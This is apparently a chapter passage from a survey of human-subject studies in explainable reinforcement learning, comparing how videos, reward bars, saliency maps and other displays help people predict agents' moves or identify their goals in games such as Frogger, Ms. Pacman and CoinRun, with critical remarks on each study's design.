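In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) asked people questions whose answers could be checked against the facts. Their system makes short videos of an agent, using statistics collected while it trains and plays. It counts how often the agent visits each state, takes each action there and moves on to each possible next state. Unlike the entries in a belief map, these are counts of actual visits, all weighted equally.

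The system uses the statistics to select moments for the video. It can pick the states the agent visited most or least often, or those in which its choices varied most or least. It can also pick high points, which the agent values at least as much as any state that might follow, and the corresponding low points. Alternatively, it can show a single longer clip of the agent's most likely route from a low point to a high point.

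The researchers made videos of three agents playing Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river, jumping between logs to reach a lilypad. They tuned one agent to play well. Another could see cars from so far away that it became too cautious. The third could see as far as the tuned agent but had a different reward: it lost 10,000 points for drowning instead of 200, while still earning 5,000 for reaching a lilypad. The table gives their results from 2,000 test games with three lives each.

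| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| Far-sighted | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Afraid of water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people and analysed answers from 77. They told participants that the clips showed three different players, hoping they would take the agents for humans. Each participant saw six of 11 types of summary, with all three agents side by side, and said where each player spent most time and where it needed practice. They also rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers scored the answers against the game records from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The scores below are for where the players spent their time.

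| Clips shown | Tuned | Far-sighted | Afraid of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited states | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Least visited states | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Half most visited, half least visited | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| High points | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Low points | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

No summary worked well for every agent and every question. Sequeira and Gervasio recommend mixing common and rare situations, since clips of only good or only bad moments gave people a distorted idea of an agent's ability. Participants' accuracy varied with the type of summary, but their confidence hardly did.

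The designers of the agent that feared water had given it a reward that defeated the purpose of the game. Participants' scores for identifying where this agent needed practice ranged from 0.44 to 0.80, so no summary did well. Sequeira and Gervasio report that participants thought it needed practice everywhere, when its real difficulty was jumping onto the logs. They attribute this mistake to the agent's monotonous behaviour.

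The scoring probably contributed too. For the question about practice, the researchers based the correct answer on the number of deaths in each region, and this agent never died in the river. A participant who noticed that it avoided water and answered "the river" would have lost marks.

The ratings of overall ability have a similar problem. For this agent, the distance between the ratings and the facts was 0.98 or 0.99 whatever people watched. The agent's results never varied, because it reached only level 1 and lost all three lives in every game. The measure compares the spread of two sets of numbers as well as their averages, so any variation in the ratings was bound to produce a large distance. When the researchers compared how people ranked the three agents, several summaries did well. The mixture of common and rare situations scored 0.06 on both questions.

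Participants thus learned something about the players' relative skill. Nobody asked them what a player was trying to reach or avoid, which would have shown whether they could recognise the faulty reward. The study also had no comparison group that watched randomly chosen clips.

### Predicting the next move

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested predictions directly. Their method trains an extra network, an *influence predictor*, for each source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object. For a source *c*, it learns

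$$U_c(s,a)=|r_c|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s',a').$$

The rule for influence predictors resembles the one for belief maps, which follows the action the agent prefers. An influence predictor instead follows the action that leads most strongly to its own source of reward, even if that source is a danger the agent would avoid. With a penalty of 1 and the researchers' γ of 0.5, a hazard's influence is 1 when the agent is one move away, 0.5 at two moves and 0.25 at three, so it measures how close the danger is. If the agent always steers round the hazard, a belief map would show no visits to it, and a contrastive map might not show it either.

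To answer a question like "why not down?", the system simulates the agent's route and the user's alternative, averages each influence along both, and reports the differences in words. A typical explanation is that going down would take the agent through regions influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles, and that "going up feels safer". These explanations don't always match the agent's choices. When the researchers combined the predictors to choose actions, the chosen actions matched the agent's 72% of the time, or 76% with a trained classifier. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was fairly strong.

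In the experiment, 81 people watched an agent that had to reach a green square on a small grid and predicted whether it would go up or down. The researchers decided which objects were dangerous only after each participant's first prediction, so that everyone was wrong and had something to learn. Participants then saw the correct answer and, depending on their group, an explanation. They made two more predictions with the same dangerous objects.

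One comparison group saw a heatmap of the agent's highest learned value in each state. Another saw the average Q-value along each route, for example 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. A final group saw only the correct answer.

| Explanation | Correct in round 2 | Correct in round 3 | Correct in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 19 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Heatmap of values | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 12 of 19 (63%) |
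| Average Q-values | 17 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Only the difference between the experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. With about 20 people in each group, the study was too small to show whether the sentences were better than the heatmap.

Participants found the sentences easier to understand, rating them 4.38 out of 5 on average, against 3.28 for the Q-values and 3.00 for the heatmap. Seven of the 19 people who saw the heatmap described it as not useful. The researchers also coded the reasons participants gave for their predictions. Of those who had read the sentences, 71% used the kind of information their explanation contained, compared with 28% of the Q-value group and 21% of the heatmap group. The Q-value and heatmap groups still relied heavily on what they had seen the agent do before.

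The heatmap's poor results suggest that a coloured grid may need explaining, but they aren't evidence against belief maps. A heatmap of values shows how much future reward the agent expects from each square, whether or not it will ever go there. The study didn't include a display of expected visits.

The sentences also told participants which objects were dangerous, an advantage that has little to do with the agent's inner workings. A participant who had read that the blue obstacles were dangerous only had to pick the route with fewer of them. The comparison would have been fairer if the heatmap had also labelled the dangerous objects. The researchers also applied their method to Crafter, a more complex survival game, but they report only how well the predictors matched the agent's values there and give no results from people.

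### Unfamiliar starting points

An agent's behaviour in familiar places can be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, therefore showed people videos that began in unfamiliar states. A separate exploration policy moves the agent to a new part of the environment, and then the agent's own policy takes over. This guarantees that the agent can reach the starting point. In the experiment, the researchers hand-coded the exploration policy to cover the grid evenly.

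The grid had four connected rooms, and the agent had trained from only one of them. Each participant watched ten videos and answered ten questions. In one task, they saw the agent in another room, where it usually failed, and chose which of three continuations was its own. One of the two false continuations always succeeded, and the other failed in a visibly different way. In another task, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal.

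| Videos shown | Chose the right continuation | Participants | Predicted success or failure | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs from the training room | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Runs with the agent's most decisive moments | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Runs from unfamiliar states | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

The unfamiliar states significantly improved accuracy in the first task, but only to about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. In the second task, the three groups did not differ significantly. The agents in that task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, always answering "fail" would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any group was.

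Guessing would get a third of the answers right, so a score of 4% means that the ordinary videos misled participants. The videos accurately showed the agent succeeding in the training room. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere, which would lead them to choose the continuation in which it succeeds. A belief map from the training room could mislead people in the same way, even if it matched the Q-values exactly.

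The groups were very small, and the participants were online workers who probably had little experience of such agents. Frost and colleagues suggest that developers with more time might learn more from the videos. The study measured whether people could recognise and predict behaviour, not whether they could identify an unknown goal.

### Explaining a failure with a picture

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) used an agent's expectations to help people find out why it had failed. Their agent learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. They trained a second model on the same experience in reverse order to predict what came before. Given an action the user would have preferred, the two models together produce a picture of the surroundings in which the agent would have taken it.

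Seventy people watched simulated robots fail to make coffee in four scenarios. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava, so that participants could not rely on common sense. The robots had trained in a kitchen that never changed, and the researchers then moved, removed or blocked something. All participants saw a video and four snapshots of each failure. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated picture of what the robot had expected. To identify the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

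| What the researchers changed | Correct with the pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object that the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| **All four scenarios** | **65%** | **27%** |

The difference was statistically significant in every scenario. The explanation group also reported less mental effort and took about as long as the control group. Of the experiments described here, this one best supports the idea that people can use an agent's expectations to diagnose a mistake. The task resembles using a belief map to diagnose the locked corridor in the two-room building.

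However, the control group had no picture of what the kitchen should look like. Much of the benefit might come from comparing the kitchen with how it looked before, in which case an ordinary photograph of the original kitchen would work just as well. Giving a third group that photograph would show whether the agent's own expectations add anything. They might well help when an agent has learned something false about a kitchen that nobody has changed.

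People who saw the pictures were also more satisfied and reported more trust in the agent. Both groups had watched the same robots fail at the same tasks, so better performance can't explain the extra trust. People may trust a system more when they can see why it fails, but seeing why it fails isn't always a good reason to rely on it. The participants knew from the start that the robot's objective was to make coffee.

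### Correct predictions and mistaken goals

A prediction test can separate two beliefs about an agent's goal only if the beliefs lead to different predictions. In the CoinRun training levels, someone who thinks the agent's goal is to reach the coin will predict its moves as well as someone who knows that it just heads right.

The experiment by Alabdulkarim and colleagues has a similar gap, because participants could predict correctly without knowing what the agent was trying to achieve. If blue squares line one route and purple circles line the other, and the agent takes the purple route, a participant may conclude that it avoids blue squares or that it likes purple circles. Either belief gives the right answer the next time the agent faces such a choice. A participant can also predict correctly with no belief about goals, by assuming that the agent will do what it did last time. In the group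 with no explanation, people most often gave the agent's earlier behaviour as their reason, and 11 of the 20 got both predictions right.

People can understand an agent's goal and still predict its behaviour wrongly, because behaviour also depends on what the agent can do and what it expects. In the study by Frost and colleagues, the participants who watched ordinary videos may have known where the agent was trying to go but overestimated its ability to get there. Someone who knows that an agent is trying to reach G1 will also mispredict its route if they wrongly assume it has noticed the locked door.

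Prediction questions can still reveal what people believe about an agent's goal if the researcher chooses situations where the agent is competent and each plausible goal would lead to a different move. In CoinRun, for example, the researcher could start the agent in the middle of a level, with the coin to its left and the end wall to its right, and ask people which way it will run.

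## Experiments in which people name the agent's goal

Prediction questions test people's beliefs about an agent's goal only indirectly. In a more direct test, *goal identification*, researchers train several agents on different rewards, show people an explanation of one agent's choice, and ask them which goal that agent has. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) proposed this in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* as one of several tests with right answers. They point out that goal questions are easy to score, while an agent's next move is often easy to guess and is only one of hundreds. However, researchers have to write several reward functions and train an agent on each. The test also doesn't suit explanations that mention the goal, because they would give away the answer.

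### Four goals in Ms. Pacman

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran this test with 100 people in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, where XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning. They used the video game Ms. Pacman, in which the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating a power pill temporarily turns the ghosts blue and lets the player eat them too. The researchers trained a separate agent for each of four goals.

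| Goal | Training reward | How often the reward comes |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 1 per dot | Every two or three steps |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | 1 per pill or blue ghost | Every 20 to 30 steps |
| Survive | 0.5 per step alive | Every step |
| Lose a life | −0.5 per step alive | Every step |

The last agent does best by getting eaten quickly. Towers and colleagues included it because people who debug agents need to recognise senseless as well as sensible behaviour.

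Each question showed a picture of the game with one of four displays. The first was a video of what the agent did after a moment similar to the one pictured, which the system found by searching recorded play. The second came from the researchers' earlier method, Temporal Reward Decomposition. It was a bar chart of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, with a sentence by the language model GPT-4o describing the pattern. The third was a sentence giving the agent's next action, such as "move right". The fourth was a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of the picture that most influence the next action.

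The researchers chose 20 game situations and produced every display for every agent in each one, which made 320 questions. Five people answered each question. Every participant saw all four displays in random order and answered four questions about each, without learning whether their answers were right. The doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) also contains this experiment and gives the full counts of participants' answers. The table shows the number of correct answers out of about 100 for each goal, with the overall accuracy below.

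| Agent's goal | Videos | Predicted rewards | Next action | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 41 | 31 | 25 | 27 |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | 69 | 31 | 18 | 21 |
| Survive | 58 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Lose a life | 45 | 51 | 26 | 16 |
| **Overall accuracy** | **53.0%** | **34.9%** | **28.7%** | **22.5%** |

Guessing would get 25% right. People did significantly better than guessing for every goal only when they saw the videos, and even then just 11 people got all four questions right.

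### Where people went wrong

With the videos, people tended to confuse goals that lead to similar behaviour. In 46 answers, they mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that eats power pills and ghosts, which was more often than they identified it correctly. An agent that clears the maze of dots will probably eat some power pills too, so in a short clip it could easily look like the other agent. The agent whose goal is to lose a life should avoid blue ghosts, which can't hurt it, until they change back. In a clip, this could look like trying to survive, and people made this mistake in 21 answers.

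Imperfect play caused confusion too. Towers and colleagues had seen their agents sometimes make poor moves. One participant asked about an agent in a video, "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make a mistake?" A video can't settle this, because it shows what the agent did and not what it expected. A belief map might, if it showed that the agent expected to keep playing long after the point where the ghost ate it.

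"Lose a life" was the only goal with negative rewards, so only its bars pointed down in the charts of predicted rewards. Someone who noticed only this could have identified that agent every time and guessed among the other three, for an accuracy of 50%. Participants were right 35% of the time, so many of them missed even this clue. When the bars were positive and people did not answer "Lose a life", they chose correctly among the remaining three goals 32% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

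Yet the charts contained more information about the agents' goals than participants managed to use. Judging by the reward rules, the surviving agent's chart should be flat, the dot-eater's should have a peak every few steps, and the chart for pills and ghosts should have only one or two peaks in 40 steps. The predictions were somewhat noisy, but a person who knew the rules could probably have told many of the charts apart. Most participants hadn't been trained to do this, and several wrote that they didn't understand the graph.

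The next action often contained too little information for anyone to identify the agent's goal. In nine of the 20 situations, agents with different goals had the same best action, so their sentences were identical. The 46 correct answers for the surviving agent overstate how well people recognized its goal, because people who saw this display answered "Survive" 144 times out of 400. Someone who gave that answer equally often without looking at the display would have been right about the surviving agent 36% of the time.

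Towers and colleagues suggest that people were more inclined to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die. The answers about the next action only partly support this, because people chose the sensible goal of eating power pills and ghosts 59 times and "Lose a life" 86 times. The pattern is clearer across all four displays combined. People answered "Lose a life" to 311 of 1,600 questions, though it was the correct answer to about 400, and they chose each of the other goals more than 400 times. Observers who start out thinking that senseless goals are unlikely would answer in roughly this way. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it is unhelpful to an engineer whose agent has learned a senseless goal.

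For the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues conclude that people consistently misread the maps because the features that matter to a network are not the ones people would expect for that goal. They may be right, but if everyone had guessed at random, the most popular answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about a third of the time. The best evidence of misreading comes from the agent whose goal was to lose a life, where 37 answers gave the goal as eating dots and only 16 were correct.

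### Confidence and understanding

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The table gives their accuracy at each level, with the two lowest levels combined because people rarely chose "very unconfident".

| Display | Unconfident or very unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 38% | 49% | 56% | 60% |
| Predicted rewards | 35% | 33% | 37% | 35% |
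| Next action | 33% | 29% | 30% | 21% |
| Saliency map | 18% | 25% | 24% | 24% |

People who were very confident after reading the next action were right in 10 of 48 answers (20.8%). Their confidence was no guide to accuracy, though guessing would give 12 right answers, so the result doesn't show that confidence made people worse. People felt confident or very confident in 55% of their answers about the next action, and 28% of those answers were right. With the videos, confidence was some guide to accuracy.

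Ratings of the displays were just as misleading. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how well each display helped them understand the goal, people gave the next action 3.50 and the videos 3.56, although the videos nearly doubled their accuracy. They rated the predicted rewards lowest, at 3.01, even though that display came second in accuracy. The next action was described in a short, clear sentence, and people may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the agent.

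### How far to trust the result

Each display received 400 answers, and the gap between the videos and the other displays is too large to be an accident of sampling. The results for single goals are much less certain, because each comes from about 100 answers and could easily be off by ten percentage points. Four questions per display are also too few to measure how well any one person understood it. Towers and colleagues say that next time they would ask more questions and check that people are paying attention. The average time per question fell from over 30 seconds at the start to about 15 at the end, so some participants may have been answering without much thought, which would make every display look worse than it is.

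The researchers invented both displays that scored highest. They randomised the order and published the anonymised answers, so there is no particular reason to suspect the numbers. But they also chose what to compare their displays with, and a bare description of the next move is easy to outperform. The displays also differ in several ways at once. The videos show the future, but they also move and show whole scenes from the game, and this experiment can't separate the effects of those advantages.

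Towers and colleagues describe no group that saw the game without an explanation. This matters less for the overall accuracy, because such a group would have averaged 25%. Every situation appeared equally often with all four agents, so the picture alone gave no clue to the goal. The group would still have shown which goals people favour when they have no evidence. A more useful comparison would have been a randomly chosen clip of the same agent playing. Without it, we can't tell whether finding a *similar* moment helped or whether any few seconds of play would have worked just as well.

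The test is also easier than the real task, because participants chose from a list that contained the right answer, while an engineer with a misbehaving agent has no such list. The researchers also scored answers against the training reward. If an agent had learned to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did, a participant who correctly identified its goal would have been marked wrong.

### What this means for a belief map

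None of the four displays was a belief map, so the results don't show whether people can read one. The 53% for videos may not carry over, because a video shows one course of events in order, with the ghosts moving, while a belief map mixes many possible futures. The poor results for charts and saliency maps don't establish that a belief map would fail, but they do suggest that people without training struggle with abstract pictures of what a network has computed.

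The game these agents play has far too many states to list, but a belief map could count expected visits to each square of the maze instead. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that expects to die after 20 steps would have about 18 expected visits in total, while one that expects to survive indefinitely would have 100. The map of the agent that wants to lose a life would therefore be much fainter than the others, which might reveal its goal, as the negative rewards did. Scaling each map so that its largest entry was 1 would remove much of this clue.

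The other three agents would be harder to tell apart, since they all run through the same corridors. A map with many visits to power pills could belong to the agent rewarded for eating them or to the agent that tries to survive, which can use them as protection from ghosts. An entry for eating blue ghosts might distinguish these two, but the designer would have to think to include it.

A fair trial of belief maps would add one to this experiment as a fifth display. Comparing people who know the reward rules with people who don't would also be useful, because Yau and colleagues intended their maps for practitioners, and the participants here were members of the public.

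### Reward bars

Reward decomposition, which splits the Q-value by type of reward, is a closer relative of the belief map. The display has one bar for each type *c*:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

If every event of a given type has the same reward, the true length of its bar is that reward times the expected visits to the event. A set of reward bars is therefore like a belief map with the states grouped by reward type and the expected visits multiplied by the rewards. The grouping makes the viewer's task much easier, because the labels list everything the agent could be rewarded for. Someone looking at a belief map has to guess which of the visited places matter.

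In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people who had never studied AI, most of them students. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which a tank had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The game had six types of reward, such as those for damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one. One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game. At the end, everyone wrote a description of how the agent made its decisions, which the researchers scored for four basic ideas, with small adjustments for finer points and errors.

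Only the group that saw both displays scored significantly higher than the control group. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than people who hadn't, while the benefit of saliency maps was smaller and not statistically significant. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. This is weak evidence that they had worked out the agent's objective, because every agent of this kind tries to maximise its score. The researchers had also introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so some people may have repeated the tutorial.

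Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, made a rarer and more impressive observation. They noticed that the agent expected large penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy and would later hit a friend only if it had no other option. The agent had learned these expectations during training, when it sometimes attacked at random, and kept them after the random attacks stopped. So a few people without any background in AI used a display of an agent's expectations to find a false one, as an engineer might do with a belief map. They couldn't have found it by watching the trained agent, because it behaved sensibly. Still, most of the people who saw the bars did not mention it.

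Participants predicted the agent's target before each attack, and more information sometimes made their predictions worse. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the control group the most accurate. At one of these points, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while someone with both displays tried to weigh up everything they had seen and got it wrong. People with both displays also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. When the agent made a surprising choice, no group did better than guessing.

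### Which reward does the agent care about most?

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing goal identification in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents with different priorities, then asked people which reward type in each pair the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. After exclusions, 127 people judged four agents driving on a motorway and another 159 judged three agents playing Pacman.

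The researchers tested two kinds of help. Some people saw reward bars and others didn't. Separately, some saw moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that looks for situations where the choice of action greatly affects the agent's estimated reward. The others saw moments drawn at random from recorded play. People with reward bars saw still images, and people without them saw short videos.

Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only for people who didn't see the bars. One of the harder questions was about a driver with a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. These are the shares of people who correctly said that it gave more weight to speeding up than to changing lanes.

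| | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS moments |
|---|---|---|
| No reward bars | 18% | 26% |
| Reward bars | 44% | 55% |

Guessing among three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time, so people who watched the videos did worse than chance. Septon and colleagues suggest that combining the two methods helped in close cases like this one. But they picked the example after seeing the results, and the difference between 44% and 55% is well within the margin of error.

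The test favoured the bars, as Septon and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. The bars were most closely linked to the correct answers in the Pacman study. The size of a reward doesn't determine what an agent concentrates on there, because the maze contains far more normal pills than power pills. For example, an agent that expects 30 discounted visits to normal pills worth 1 each and two to power pills worth 5 each would have bars of 30 and 10, although it gains more from each power pill. The researchers therefore decided which answers were right by watching the agents play and looking at their Q-values. The bars showed participants some of the same Q-values, so those participants saw part of the evidence used to decide the correct answers.

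The clips of random moments are the closest thing in these experiments to a display of visits. Septon and colleagues drew them evenly from recorded play, so a situation's chance of appearing matched how often the agent was in it. In Pacman, people learned significantly less from these clips than from the HIGHLIGHTS clips. This fits the earlier point that frequent visits need not mean high reward, since an agent spends much of its time where nothing important happens. But the comparison is only weak evidence about belief maps, because five clips are a very small sample of an agent's visits, while a map would show the whole distribution for one particular choice.

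### Altered images

An observer can also learn about an agent's goal from what would make the agent act differently. For example, if Pacman turns away from the shortest route to a pill, but would have taken that route without a ghost nearby, it was probably avoiding the ghost. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to make a small change to a game picture so that the agent would choose a different action.

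One Pacman agent learned from the ordinary rewards, which made blue ghosts the most valuable target. A second was rewarded only for power pills, and a third for every step on which no ghost killed it. Participants saw each agent in five situations and chose, from a list of six objects, up to two that mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point for each agent if they chose the right object and no wrong one, and they could also choose Pacman without losing the point. Someone who chose one object other than Pacman at random would average 0.6 points out of 3.

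| Group | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No altered images | 30 | 0.80 |
| Images from an older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Images from the new method | 23 | 1.65 |

The new images significantly improved the scores, but part of the difference may come from removing careless people from the new method's group and not from the control group. All three groups began with 30 people. Huber and colleagues excluded participants who never looked at the altered images, gave nonsensical answers or finished much too quickly, and the first rule couldn't apply to people who had no such images. The new method's group lost seven people and the control group lost none.

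It is also odd that the older images seemed to help at all, because the Pacman agents took the intended action only 20% to 28% of the time when given them, compared with 46% to 59% for the new images. The older images were therefore often wrong about what would change the agent's action, and people may have learned more from noticing which objects the generator altered than from the specific claim in each image.

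Knowing an agent's goal didn't help people choose between agents in a second task. Participants picked which of two agents should play for them if they wanted points or a long game, and the groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues explain that choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. Many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn large rewards by eating blue ghosts.

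Better answers did not make people more satisfied with what they saw, either. The control group rated its satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5, significantly higher than the 3.20 from people who saw the older images. People who saw the new images were no more satisfied than the control group, and some participants complained about visual glitches. As in the study by Towers and colleagues, choosing a method by its ratings would have led to the wrong choice.

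### Teaching an objective with chosen examples

The displays so far explain whatever situation the agent is in, or moments selected by a general rule. Another approach chooses examples that rule out wrong ideas about the reward. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, by Huang, Held, Abbeel and Dragan (2019), is an early example. It treats the human viewer as doing inverse reinforcement learning, and selects demonstrations from which such a viewer could recover the robot's reward.

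*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) developed this idea by keeping track of what the viewer might still believe. In its example, a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and 3 points for crossing mud. In the first demonstration, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid some mud. The viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps, but might now think that the robot would avoid mud however long the detour. So the next demonstration shows the robot crossing mud that would take four extra steps to avoid. The viewer can then infer that the penalty for mud is between the penalties for two and four steps.

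Each demonstration gives the viewer a condition on the reward weights **w**:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\left(\mu_{\text{robot}}-\mu_{\text{alternative}}\right)\ge 0.$$

The two μ's are the successor features of the robot's route and of an alternative, with entries for features such as mud crossed and steps taken. A contrastive map gives the same kind of condition. A demonstration is informative only if the viewer thinks of the right alternative. Standard inverse reinforcement learning considers every route that initially differs from the robot's by one action. Lee and colleagues argue that people instead imagine what the robot would do if it had the reward they currently have in mind. Their system samples rewards that a viewer could still believe, works out the route for each, and shows the demonstration that rules out the most of them.

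Lee and colleagues tested it with 216 people in three small worlds. Participants knew which features affected the reward but not by how much, and abstract shapes hid what the features stood for. After watching five or seven demonstrations in a world, they had to draw the robot's best route in six new layouts. The researchers rated a layout as hard if few of the rewards a viewer might still consider possible would lead to the correct route. Hard layouts can therefore distinguish people who know the objective from those with only a rough idea of it.

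| Layouts | Chosen with the viewer's beliefs in mind | Chosen by the earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 83% correct | 90% correct |
| Hard | 44% correct | 37% correct |

Both differences were statistically significant, though the one for hard layouts was barely so, and they cancelled out overall. People who saw the new selection also reported more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suspect that some early demonstrations were too surprising to take in. Their system also uses a general model of viewers' beliefs and doesn't check what each person has learned, so it can't slow down for someone who has fallen behind.

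The study measured how well people understood the reward only by the routes they drew. A participant who drew the right route through a hard layout probably had a fairly good idea of how large the penalty for mud was, but nobody asked them to state it. Even with examples chosen to teach the objective and a list of everything that affects it, people got more than half of the hard layouts wrong.
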